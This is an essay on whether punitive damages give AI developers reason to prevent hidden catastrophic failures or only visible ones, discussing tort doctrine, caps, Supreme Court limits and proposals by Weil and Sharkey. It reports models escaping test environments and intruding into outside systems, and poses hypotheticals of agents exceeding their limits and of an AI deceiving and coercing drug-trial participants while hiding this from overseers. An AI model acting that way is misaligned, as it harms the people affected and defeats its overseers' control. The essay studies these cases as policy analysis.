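# Do Punitive Damages Against AI Developers Deter the Most Dangerous Failures or Only the Most Visible?

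## What punitive damages are and when a court can award them

Punitive damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay beyond the victim's loss, to punish the wrongdoer and deter others. They are part of tort law, the civil law under which people sue over injuries, and each U.S. state has its own rules for them. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face such claims. Whether the threat of punitive damages makes their systems safer depends on which failures can lead to an award.

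If a chatbot talks for months with a distressed teenager and plays a part in the teenager's death, the family has the chat logs, a company to sue and a loss that every juror will understand. If a model breaks out of its test environment, as agents that OpenAI was testing did in July 2026, and harms almost no one, there is hardly any loss to sue over. Yet the escape may be the more important warning, since the same weakness in a more capable model could cause damage on a very large scale. Punitive damages might push developers to prevent both kinds of failure, or only those that leave a grieving plaintiff. Which they do depends in large part on the rules that courts apply before awarding them.

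### Compensation, fault and punishment

Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's losses, such as medical bills, lost earnings, pain, or the death of a relative. Courts presume that this sum fully compensates the plaintiff, so any punitive damages they add need a separate justification.

*Unfinished Business* (Tager, Nemetz and Longoria-Green, 2023) traces punitive damages to eighteenth-century England. The paper was written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants tighter limits on these awards, which may bias its claims that they are excessive. In *Huckle v. Money*, agents of King George III held a journeyman printer for six hours while they looked for the people behind a seditious pamphlet. The jury gave him almost 300 times his weekly wage, and Lord Camden let the sum stand because the agents had used arbitrary power against a subject. The printer had lost very little,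 but the jury was punishing an affront and a threat to everyone else's liberty. The doctrine therefore began with a case much like an AI near miss, an event that does little harm but shows that a much larger harm was possible. American courts have since limited such awards considerably.

A plaintiff must establish liability before a court can award punitive damages, and can do so in several ways. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that this duty of care already binds frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and rarely add to the list.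 A product defect is a flaw in a product's manufacture, design or warnings, and how strict the maker's liability is varies by state. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software counts as a product. The most common answer was that it does not, unless it is part of a physical product.

### What the plaintiff must prove

A punitive award requires more than this, and in most states the plaintiff must also show something close to deliberate wrongdoing. Researchers for the Connecticut General Assembly (2003) described the typical case as an act done intentionally or with reckless indifference to the rights of others.

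California's rule matters here because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there. Under the state's *Civil Code section 3294*, the plaintiff must prove oppression, fraud or malice by "clear and convincing evidence". Malice includes both intent to injure and despicable conduct with "a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard than the preponderance of the evidence required in an ordinary civil claim, which means that the claim is more likely true than not, but it is less strict than the criminal standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Punitive Damages in Medical Malpractice Actions* found that most states used it for punitive awards in malpractice suits, while Colorado requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

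For a company to owe punitive damages in California, the conscious disregard must also lie with an officer, director or managing agent, or one of those people must have authorized or ratified what an employee did. If an engineer knows that a safeguard fails one time in five and tells nobody senior, the developer may well be negligent, but it probably owes no punitive damages. It might owe them if the engineer had told a director who approved the release anyway. Because punitive damages depend on what senior people knew, a developer is less likely to owe them for a hazard that nobody has measured.

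Recklessness, the usual minimum for punitive damages, means going ahead despite a known, serious risk. Hawaii's highest court recently adopted a more exact test, as the American Law Institute's *Supreme Court of Hawai’i Adopts Draft § 39 of the Restatement* (2025) reports. The court took both the standard for punitive damages and the definition of recklessness from the institute's Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law. Under that definition, a person is reckless if they know of a risk, or of facts that make it obvious, and skip a precaution whose burden is so small relative to the risk that skipping it shows indifference. In principle, this favours claims over very dangerous failures, since even an expensive precaution can seem a small burden relative to an enormous possible harm, but someone must still be injured before there is a case.

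### State caps

Many states limit the size of punitive awards. The law firm Faegre Drinker's survey *Damages Caps in Product Liability Cases* (2024) lists no statutory cap for product suits in California, New York or Illinois, while Nebraska allows no punitive damages. According to Tager and colleagues, a common cap is the greater of a fixed sum or a multiple of compensatory damages.

To show how the states differ, the last column applies each state's limit to the same hypothetical case. In it, a plaintiff proves recklessness and wins $2 million in compensation, half for economic loss and half for pain and distress.

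| State | Limit on punitive damages | Most the plaintiff could receive on top of $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| California | No statutory cap | Whatever the Constitution allows |
| New Jersey | Greater of $350,000 or 5 times compensation | $10 million |
| Florida, ordinary case | Greater of $500,000 or 3 times compensation | $6 million |
| Florida, known danger and purely financial motive | Greater of $2 million or 4 times compensation | $8 million |
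| Texas | Greater of $200,000 or twice economic loss plus up to $750,000 of non-economic loss | $2.75 million |
| Colorado | Generally equal to compensation | $2 million |
| Virginia | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Washington | No award unless a statute permits it | Nothing |

If the $2 million were instead the $20,000 that a small firm might spend cleaning up after an escaped model, the developer could owe at most $350,000 in punitive damages in New Jersey and $20,000 in Colorado, however bad the escape might have been.

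Florida also limits repeated punitive awards, which matters for any product with many users. Under the Florida Legislature's *Punitive damages; limitation* (2005), a defendant that has already paid punitive damages for a course of conduct can usually block further awards for it, and selling similar units with the same design defect counts as one course of conduct. A judge may let a later jury award more if the earlier awards were clearly insufficient, but must subtract those awards from the new one. The first plaintiff to win may therefore receive most of the punitive damages the defendant ever pays for that conduct.

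### The constitutional limits

Even without a cap, the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids "grossly excessive" awards. The U.S. Supreme Court's *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996) began with a man who discovered that the company had repainted his new car without telling him. An Alabama jury gave him $4,000 for the car's lost value and $4 million in punitive damages, roughly $4,000 for each of about a thousand repainted cars that BMW had sold across the country. Alabama's highest court halved the punitive sum. The justices in Washington threw out even the $2 million, which was 500 times the man's loss, and gave courts three guideposts for judging an award:

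- how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was;
- the ratio between the punitive award and the plaintiff's actual or potential harm;
- the gap between the award and the civil penalties for comparable conduct.

BMW changed its policy five days after the verdict, promising to disclose every repair nationwide. The plaintiff took this as proof that the award worked. The U.S. Supreme Court reasonably replied that the change did not show whether a smaller award would have worked as well. The case is still a clear example of a punitive verdict changing a company's conduct within a week, although the change concerned only the disclosure of minor repairs such as paint touch-ups.

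In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court set rough limits on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. An insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer, taken the case to trial and lost, after assuring him and his wife that their assets were safe. The couple won $1 million for their distress and $145 million in punitive damages. The Court set no fixed limit, but it said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be upheld, and that the limit may be one to one where compensation is already substantial. It also listed factors that make conduct reprehensible: physical rather than economic harm, disregard for health or safety, a financially vulnerable target, repetition, and malice or deceit. A death after months of chatbot conversations could meet several of these, while an AI system's escape that took up some of a company's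 staff time would be unlikely to meet more than one or two.

Utah's highest court had defended the $145 million partly on the ground that State Farm's secretive methods would bring punishment in at most one case in 50,000. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument because it had little to do with what the couple had suffered. Yet in *Gore* the Court had accepted that a higher ratio may be proper where an injury is "hard to detect", and it repeated the point in *State Farm*. This leaves room for higher ratios when failures are hidden, but nobody can say how much.

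In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think of all the other smokers in Oregon. Jurors may consider harm to others as evidence of how reprehensible the conduct was, and a lawyer may argue that conduct which hurt nobody else still posed a grave risk to the public. Justice Stevens dissented. He compared punitive damages to a criminal sentence because both punish a public wrong, and he saw no reason to exclude harm to other victims.

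For a near miss, the most important limit in *Williams* is that the ratio can include only potential harm to the plaintiff. Suppose an escaped model enters a company's computers and costs it $200,000, but could easily have cost it $5 million. At nine to one, the actual loss supports $1.8 million in punitive damages and the potential loss supports $45 million. If the model could also have done $10 billion of damage to hospitals and power stations, that damage would not count in the ratio. The company's lawyer could mention it only to show how reprehensible the developer's conduct was.

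In practice, courts apply these limits less strictly than their wording suggests. Tager and colleagues cite a study of 318 federal appellate decisions from 2004 to 2012 in which courts had cut only 21 percent of the punitive awards, and a count of at least 89 awards of $100 million or more between *State Farm* and 2020. They offer this as evidence that the law is failing. For a developer, it means that a very large verdict is still possible, at least where compensation is large.

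### When the developer cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof when it owes more in damages than it owns. Damages beyond its assets don't deter it, so no rule about the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages helps in that case.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion and runs a 1 percent risk this year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its expected loss is $100 million. A safeguard that removes the risk costs $300 million. That is less than the expected harm but $200 million more than the developer's expected loss, so a company that considers only its own finances will not buy it. Even if a court could triple the damages to $300 billion, the developer's expected loss would still be $100 million.

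Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law cannot give a company a financial reason to take proper care against harms larger than its capitalization. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms anyway, because the judges consider an "enormous" or "indeterminate" bill unfair. The arithmetic leaves out that executives care about their careers and reputations, and that some also want to avoid killing people. A richer developer has more to lose, which raises the threshold, but a bad enough catastrophe would exceed any company's means.

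### Danger and visibility

A failure's danger and its visibility are separate. Danger is the probability of the failure multiplied by the harm it would do. Visibility is the probability that someone soon notices the harm, traces it to the developer and can sue without great difficulty. The table gives illustrative ratings of five AI failures on both scales, based on judgement about typical cases rather than measurement.

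| Failure | Danger | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-assistance crash | Medium: likely somewhere in a large fleet, a few victims at a time | High: a wreck, a police report, known victims |
| Chatbot's part in a self-harm death | Medium: rare for any one user, but there are many users | High once the family finds the conversations |
| Help to a weapon-maker | High: improbable, but with possibly thousands of deaths | Low before an attack, and the attacker has reason to hide the help |
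| Agent acting outside its limits | Medium to high: mostly small losses, with a chance of a very large one | Low to medium: the developer holds most of the records |
| Slow harm spread over many users | Medium to high: likely, slight for each person, large in total | Low: few users could prove their own loss |

The harms in the top two rows already lead to lawsuits, and a jury has awarded punitive damages against Tesla over a driver-assistance crash. For the harms in the lower rows, the obstacles are both practical and legal. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who steals bank logins with an AI system's help, where the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Damage to elections or to public information is even harder to bring to court because it is not easily framed as a physical injury or a property loss.

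The ratings in the danger column are harder to judge than those in the visibility column. If help to a weapon-maker has one chance in a million each year of leading to 10,000 deaths, the expected toll is a hundredth of a death a year, far below that of ordinary road accidents. At one chance in a thousand, it is ten deaths a year, and nobody has the data to choose between those figures with much confidence. Developers partly control how visible their failures are. A company that keeps full records of what its agents access and change makes their failures easier to trace, both for its own engineers and for anyone who wants to sue.

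## The case that punitive damages can price hidden and catastrophic risk

A developer that pays only for the failures people trace to it pays for less harm than it causes. Economists have long argued that punitive damages should make up the difference. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has extended the argument to AI catastrophes so large that no court could make a company pay for them. If they are right, a failure's low visibility is a reason to award more in the few cases that reach a court.

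### The multiplier rule

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Let H be the harm, p the chance that a court holds the injurer liable for it, and D the total damages when that happens. The injurer expects to pay p × D. A company that weighs only its own costs will take the right amount of care if it expects to pay for the full harm, so p × D should equal H, and D should equal H/p. Compensation makes up H of that total, and punitive damages make up the rest, H/p − H, or H(1 − p)/p.

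If a failure does $10 million of harm and one such failure in four leads to liability, total damages should be $40 million, of which $30 million is punitive. Over four failures, the developer causes $40 million of harm and pays $40 million, all of it in one case. Suppose a $6 million safeguard would prevent one of these failures. With compensation alone, each failure costs the developer $2.5 million on average, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. Under the multiplier rule, each failure costs it $10 million on average, so it does. Awards can also be too high. If total damages were $80 million, the developer would have reason to spend up to $20 million to prevent a $10 million harm.

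The table keeps the harm at $10 million and changes only the chance of liability.

| Chance of liability | Total damages | Punitive part | Punitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $10 million | Nothing | 0 |
| 1 in 2 | $20 million | $10 million | 1 |
| 1 in 4 | $40 million | $30 million | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | $100 million | $90 million | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $990 million | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $9.99 billion | 999 |

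The failures that are hardest to detect therefore call for the largest awards. A death after months of saved chatbot conversations, with a family ready to sue, belongs near the top of the table, and on this reasoning it calls for little or no punitive award, however callous the company was. An agent that quietly damages other firms' systems belongs near the bottom. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that this conflicts with existing law, under which courts consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is. They allow one other reason for deterrent awards, to take away the illicit satisfaction people get from malicious acts, but it has little relevance to a company that skimped on testing.

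The table also shows how the constitutional limit on ratios weakens deterrence. A ratio of nine to one is right when one failure in ten leads to liability. If the true figure is one in a hundred and the court stops at nine to one, the developer expects to pay only $1 million for each $10 million of harm. In *State Farm*, Utah's highest court estimated that punishment follows in one case in 50,000. At that rate, the multiplier rule would turn the couple's $1 million in compensation into total damages of $50 billion. The jury's punitive award of $145 million, which the U.S. Supreme Court found far too large, would have been right for a chance of one in 146, so on the Utah court's estimate it was far too small to deter.

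A court applying the rule must estimate p, but it sees only the failures that came to light. The best evidence about the others is usually in the developer's records. The rule also stops working at the extremes, since a court cannot multiply damages for a failure that never leads to liability, and a large enough multiple will push damages above what the company owns.

Courts have not adopted the rule. In AXRP's *28 – Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil guessed that this is because many lawyers think punitive damages exist to express society's disapproval and see no reason to punish a company merely because it was hard to catch. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that awards against corporations punish the right people, because shareholders and customers often bear the cost while the culpable employees do not. The awards can still deter in that case if managers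 care about the company's potential losses.

### Societal damages

The multiplier rule determines how much the defendant pays, but not who should receive it. In the example above, the one victim in four who wins collects $40 million for a $10 million loss, and the other three get nothing. Sharkey (2003), in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, proposed treating the surplus as compensation owed to other people. A jury would set individual damages for the plaintiff and separate "societal" damages for others whom the defendant directly harmed but who are not before the court.

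When Sharkey wrote, eight states had split-recovery statutes, which send a share of punitive awards to public or court-run funds. She took Iowa's statute as the model for cases where the absent victims can be identified, and proposed specialised funds for diffuse harm. She also argued that juries were already compensating society in a crude way. Punitive damages were more common in product and fraud cases, where a defendant that has hurt one person has often hurt many. In a 1996 survey of large counties, plaintiffs who won at trial received them in 12.8 percent of product cases (excluding asbestos and breast implants) and 15.4 percent of fraud cases, compared with 4.5 percent of all cases.

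Sharkey applied the idea of societal damages to AI in a May 2026 essay for the website Truth on the Market. The idea suits AI failures that cause slow harm spread over many users particularly well. Suppose a faulty assistant costs 100,000 people $200 each. Hardly anyone will sue over that amount, but if one user does and wins, the jury could award her the $200 and order the developer to pay almost $20 million into a fund from which the other users could claim. The multiplier rule gives the same total, because only one loss in 100,000 led to liability, but societal damages direct the money to the people who suffered the losses.

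The legal footing for societal damages is uncertain. Sharkey read *State Farm* as mainly a limit on punishment for conduct in other states, which would leave room for awards covering harm to a state's own residents. Four years later, *Williams* barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to anyone outside the case. Societal damages could survive that ruling only if courts agreed that they are compensation rather than punishment.

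They also require that somebody has suffered a loss. When an escaped model does $20,000 of damage but could have done $10 billion, there are no absent victims to compensate. The multiplier rule doesn't help either, because under it a company that is certain to be caught owes only for the harm that happened.

### Bringing a catastrophe's cost forward

Weil's proposal is meant for harm that has not happened. He set it out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and was still presenting it in February 2026, when Harvard Law School announced a talk on it in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). He would combine punitive damages with strict liability for advanced AI and compulsory insurance, but the punitive damages are the part that addresses catastrophes.

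He begins with a developer that keeps the profits of a risky system while other people bear most of the risk. In the AXRP interview he imagined a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50 billion. U.S. regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh safety rules. At that rate, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion. The company would still gain from taking the bet, even though the expected loss to the world is larger than the company's expected gain before counting future generations.

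Compensation cannot correct this, because a company that causes a big enough catastrophe cannot pay the damages, and there may be no court left to hear the claim. Weil calls such risks uninsurable. He understood in 2024 that the largest liability policies covered around $10 billion, although his paper used $1 trillion as the threshold for uninsurable risk. He suggested that courts start with a low threshold and let a company raise it by showing that it could insure itself for more.

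Nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, so Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes awarding punitive damages beforehand, when a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done much worse. In his example, a company puts an AI system in charge of a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. To make the developer pay for that risk as well as the harm, each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the compensation.

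In most cases dividing the money equally would be too simple, because some failures reveal more about catastrophic risk than others. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages S that one plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct, meaning its probability multiplied by its size.
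- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is all the compensable harm that the developer should have expected to cause. Dividing one by the other gives the plaintiff's share.
- EP is an elasticity. It measures how far the catastrophic risk falls when the developer takes steps to reduce the plaintiff's kind of injury. If measures that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, it is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2.
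- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms, so EP/EA is above 1 for injuries with an unusually close link to catastrophe.

In a comment defending the proposal, Weil explained that the elasticity should reflect the most cost-effective precautions. A developer facing large damages for some type of injury will look for the cheapest way to prevent it. If that precaution also makes a catastrophe less likely, a heavy penalty for the injury reduces both risks. The formula puts less weight on an injury when the cheapest precaution is a patch that leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, because the penalty would mostly lead to more patches.

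### A worked example

In this invented example, a company releases an agent that manages files and accounts for businesses. Experts agree there was a 10 percent chance that the agent was capable of shutting down a regional power grid, and a 1 percent chance that it would do so if it could. A shutdown would have cost $500 billion. The combined probability is one in a thousand, so N is $500 million.

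The developer should also have expected $50 million of ordinary, compensable harm: $10 million from the agent breaking into other systems and $40 million from it deleting customers' files by mistake. Better containment would prevent break-ins and also make the grid attack much less likely, so the elasticity for break-ins is 0.8. Automatic backups are the cheapest remedy for deleted files but barely reduce the risk of a grid attack, so the elasticity for deletions is 0.05. The average elasticity, weighted by expected harm, is 0.2.

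| | Break-ins | Deleted files |
|---|---|---|
| Expected compensable harm | $10 million | $40 million |
| Elasticity compared with the average | 4 times | One quarter |
| Punitive damages for a plaintiff who lost $200,000 | $8 million | $500,000 |
| Saving from halving this harm, compensation only | $5 million | $20 million |
| Saving from halving this harm, with Weil's damages | $205 million | $32.5 million |

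If the developer owes only compensation, it gains four times as much from halving the deletions as from halving the break-ins, so its engineers would work on backups. Under Weil's punitive damages, it gains more from halving the break-ins. That cuts the catastrophic risk by 40 percent and the expected punitive damages by $200 million, while halving the deletions cuts the risk by 2.5 percent and the damages by $12.5 million.

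The elasticities affect how the formula divides punitive damages among the plaintiffs, who together should expect to receive $500 million regardless. If juries could recalculate N after every safety improvement, the division would hardly matter for deterrence. But real juries will often rely on old or rough estimates. When they do, a developer can lower its bill by having fewer cases, and the elasticities make break-ins the cases most worth avoiding.

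Estimating N is the hard part. Weil suggests that safety evaluations could supply the figure, much as in the example. Evaluators would list the ways the system might cause a catastrophe, estimate the chance that it is capable of each and the chance that it would do it, and add up the expected harm. The total is a minimum because the list will leave some routes out. Tort law could also distort the figure. In almost every state, neither a dead person's estate nor their relatives can recover damages for the value of that person's life to that person. Taken literally, this rule would allow no damages for a quick and painless human extinction, since nobody would have medical bills or bereaved relatives. Weil doubts that any court would go that far, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

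### Recklessness

The requirement of malice or recklessness would block most such awards. A careful developer can still create catastrophic risk, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Weil told AXRP that courts were unlikely to drop the requirement, and that this was a much bigger request than strict liability.

He answers that the requirement does not suit the purpose. If punitive damages exist because compensation alone deters too little, they should depend on how much harm would otherwise go uncompensated, which can be large even when nobody behaved outrageously. Other scholars had made this argument before him. Calandrillo (2012) found "no justifiable basis" in deterrence for requiring reprehensible conduct, and argued that courts must award punitive damages without it when a defendant has previously escaped liability, even by luck. Calandrillo also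 warned that huge awards for merely offensive conduct can deter too much and raise prices.

Weil's proposal has another advantage for hidden failures, because it would measure N by what the developer knew or should have known. A developer could no longer protect itself by not testing for a hazard, as it can under the recklessness rule.

Weil considers the change within the powers of state courts, which is true only where judges created the requirement. In California, the requirement is in the Civil Code, so only the legislature or the voters can remove it. Weil expects legislation to be the more likely route, but told AXRP that legislatures almost never pass laws making it easier to sue. He hopes that a legislature alarmed enough to consider banning some AI development would find liability a mild alternative.

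### Due process and potential harm

The Constitution also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. Each plaintiff in the drug trial would otherwise receive 200 times their compensation. Under a nine-to-one limit, they would receive $900,000 each, and the developer would pay $90 million in punitive damages for a risk worth $2 billion. In the worked example, the same limit would not affect the awards for deleted files, which are only 2.5 times compensation, but it would cut the awards for break-ins from 40 times compensation to nine. The limit therefore makes the largest cuts in the cases that reveal most about catastrophic risk.

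The most helpful precedent for Weil is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO, an oil and gas company, knew that Alliance had good title to some drilling rights but used a worthless deed to claim them in bad faith. A West Virginia jury awarded $19,000 in actual damages and $10 million in punitive damages, a ratio of more than 500 to one. The justices upheld the award, finding that it was not "grossly excessive" in relation to the actual and potential harm, according to a summary by Casemine, a legal database. A court can therefore uphold a very high ratio when a scheme caused little harm but could have caused much more.

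*TXO* only partly supports Weil's proposal, because TXO acted in bad faith and he wants awards against developers that did not. *Williams* later limited the potential harm counted in the ratio to what the plaintiff might have suffered, and almost all the harm in an AI catastrophe would fall on other people. A participant in the drug trial could cite their own risk of death, but not the risk of a trillion-dollar disaster. A statute would help with fair notice, which is part of due process, by warning developers in advance what they might owe. It would not obviously overcome the limit in *Williams*. A legislature might do better to send the money to a public fund and call it something other than punishment. Weil already proposes diverting part of the awards to an AI safety fund, which would bring his scheme closer to Sharkey's.

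*On the consideration of potential harm in the award of punitive damages* notes that several studies find juries and courts taking potential harm into account, although the standard view in economic theory is that they should not. A defendant who will pay in full when the large harm happens already has the right incentive, and charging for near misses too would make it pay twice. The paper finds an exception where the multiplier falls as the actual harm rises. Weil's case for an exception is simpler and, for catastrophes, convincing, because the developer will never pay for the large harm and the near miss is the only chance to charge for it. This argument applies only to harms larger than a developer and its insurers could pay for, so the economic objection still holds for smaller ones.

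### Estimating very small probabilities

A jury would have to decide whether the chance of catastrophe was one in a thousand or one in a million, and the award would differ a thousandfold depending on its answer. Weil makes three replies to this objection. First, juries already choose between rival experts on technical matters. Second, every other policy towards AI risk also depends on an estimate of its size, and regulators have to make theirs earlier, before the system has failed in a way that reveals the risk. Third, he told AXRP, individual verdicts need not be accurate because developers respond to what they expect to pay, and that expectation will be about right if juries' errors don't lean in either direction.

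That last reply is weaker than it looks, because people tend to misjudge small probabilities by multiples. Suppose the true chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is one in 10,000, so that N is $100 million. Half of juries put the chance ten times too high and set punitive damages at $1 billion. The other half put it ten times too low and set them at $10 million. Although both errors are tenfold, the average award is $505 million, about five times the correct amount. Judges who cut the largest awards would correct some of this excess, but they would also cut large awards that were right.

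Weil also has to keep hindsight from swaying juries. He says jurors will know more than a regulator would, because they will have seen how the system failed. But he also says N must be the risk a reasonable person would have estimated before deployment. These claims can both be true if jurors use the failure only as evidence of what the developer could have found out. Jurors who have just heard how a system deceived its overseers may struggle to use it so narrowly.

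A fixed rule would give juries less to estimate. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson to list the ways an AI disaster could unfold and increase punitive damages by a set formula for each item that a case matched. Weil thought the formula was arbitrary and that juries would still have a lot of discretion, because many of its criteria were matters of degree. He agreed that a legislature could enact a good formula if researchers found one whose inputs juries could estimate, but he did not think anyone had.

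### Too few near misses

If a system does no limited harm before it causes a catastrophe, courts have no case in which to award punitive damages. Weil accepts this limit. A system capable enough to hide its misconduct until it can do great damage might never produce a lawsuit, and developers who were confident of that would have no reason to fear punitive damages.

He replies that the scheme needs only a high probability that any given dangerous system will produce a near miss before it causes a catastrophe, not a large number of near misses. If developers expected that and took enough care, there might never be a punitive award. He expects near misses because a system might pursue a narrow goal regardless of whether anyone catches it later, or try something ambitious and fail. Near misses have already occurred. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed intrusions by their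 models into outside systems, according to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026).

The scheme can still work when near misses are somewhat rare, because Weil's formula contains a version of the multiplier rule. CT is the compensable harm that the developer should have expected. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a near miss costing $50 million, and no other compensable harm, CT is $5 million. When the near miss happens, the plaintiffs' losses are ten times CT, so together they receive ten times N, and the developer's expected punitive bill is still N. Weil suggests that in practice a jury could add up the harm the system has actually done instead of estimating expected harm. That would be easier, but it would remove the multiplier. The plaintiffs would share only N, and the developer would expect to pay a tenth of it.

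The company's assets limit the correction. The developer discussed earlier had $10 billion, a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, and no financial reason to buy a $300 million safeguard. In this case, N is $1 billion. If a near miss is certain to come first, the developer faces a $1 billion award that it can pay, so it buys the safeguard. If the chance of a near miss is one in ten, the award must be $10 billion, which is all the company has. If the chance is one in a hundred, the award must be $100 billion. The developer would lose only its $10 billion, an expected cost of $100 million, so it would again not buy the safeguard. Punitive damages can therefore reach risks that compensation cannot, but only where near misses are reasonably likely and the expected harm is not too large for the company to pay.

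### An unclear signal, and warnings that disappear

Cristian Trout, an independent researcher who favours government-backed insurance with risk-based fees, doubts that such awards would lead developers to make their systems safer. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely, and thinks that harms closely correlated with catastrophe may be hard to find. A developer that loses a case would learn that a jury thought its system dangerous, but not much about which danger to fix, and might decide that good lawyers were a better investment than safety research.

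Weil sees the lack of instructions as part of the appeal. Nobody in government knows what would make an advanced system safe, so he wants the people who know most about it to have the strongest reason to find out. He argues that this would also encourage research into new precautions, whereas a regulator can usually require only established ones. This reply works better for developers that can already measure their risks. If evaluations gave reasonably stable estimates of N, a company could expect to owe less as its results improved. Until they do, Trout's worry about lawyers is reasonable, especially since a good legal team can also reduce what the company pays on every other kind of claim.

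The awards might also lead developers to train their agents out of the small, embarrassing failures that lead to lawsuits and serve as warnings, without fixing whatever would cause a large failure. Weil has conceded this "potential Goodhart problem", named after the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for changing it. The public also depends on developers to look for hazards, and Ramakrishnan (2026) cites that dependence in calling liability after the fact, on its own, "in certain respects perverse" as a way of governing frontier AI. A test that reveals a hazard helps engineers, but it also gives the next plaintiff evidence, which could discourage developers from testing.

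Weil relies on his formula to deal with this. If a developer halves the compensable harm but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, CT falls by half and each remaining plaintiff's share of the punitive damages doubles, so expected punitive damages stay the same. Preventing some of the harms that serve as warnings therefore saves the developer only the compensation for them, provided that juries notice that the catastrophic risk has not changed.

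Punitive damages need at least one plaintiff, so, as Weil acknowledges, they stop working if the developer prevents all of the smaller harms. In the worked example, suppose the developer's patches stop every break-in and every deletion but leave the agent as capable of attacking the grid and as likely to try. The developer would save $50 million in compensation and $500 million in punitive damages, and the one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500 billion disaster would remain.

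## The case that punitive damages pull safety effort towards visible failures

People sue over some failures almost every time and over others almost never, so a developer that wants to pay less in damages has reason to work on the failures that bring lawsuits. A developer that fixes every small failure but leaves a large danger in place is therefore responding sensibly to the damages it faces. This incentive does little harm if the company can pay for all the safety work worth doing. But if engineers, computing power and managers' time are scarce, a danger that nobody sues over may get less attention than it would without punitive damages.

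### From failure to award

Most injuries never become lawsuits because they drop out at one of three early steps, before any lawyer or judge hears of them. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, called these steps naming, blaming and claiming. People name an injury when they realise that something has harmed them, blame when they hold a person or company responsible, and claim when they ask for a remedy. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only once they saw their condition as a problem.

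A punitive award against an AI developer depends on six stages. Someone must notice the harm, trace it to the model, have a loss that the law recognises, find a lawyer who considers the case worth taking financially, survive the developer's early motions to end the case, and show conduct that jurors resent enough to punish. The chances multiply, so a failure with a 98 percent chance of passing each stage it reaches leads to an award about 89 percent of the time, while one with a 46 percent chance at each stage leads to an award only about 1 percent of the time. A failure can therefore go almost unpunished even if it isn't secret.

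A car crash is easy to notice, but a user whose AI assistant gives her slightly bad tax advice for years may never learn that she overpaid, or may blame herself if she does. Even when a harm is noticed, it can be hard to trace to a model. If someone builds a weapon with a model's help, investigators may find the weapon but never find the conversations.

Even a victim who knows what happened may have no claim. Negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage, and covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a careless developer whose AI sales agent defrauds a customer. Under existing negligence law, the developer owes the customer nothing. He also imagines a model that repeatedly enters an outside database without damaging it. The owner may spend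 heavily to investigate the intrusions and protect itself, but tort law offers no redress. He wants courts to recognise new duties of care in such cases.

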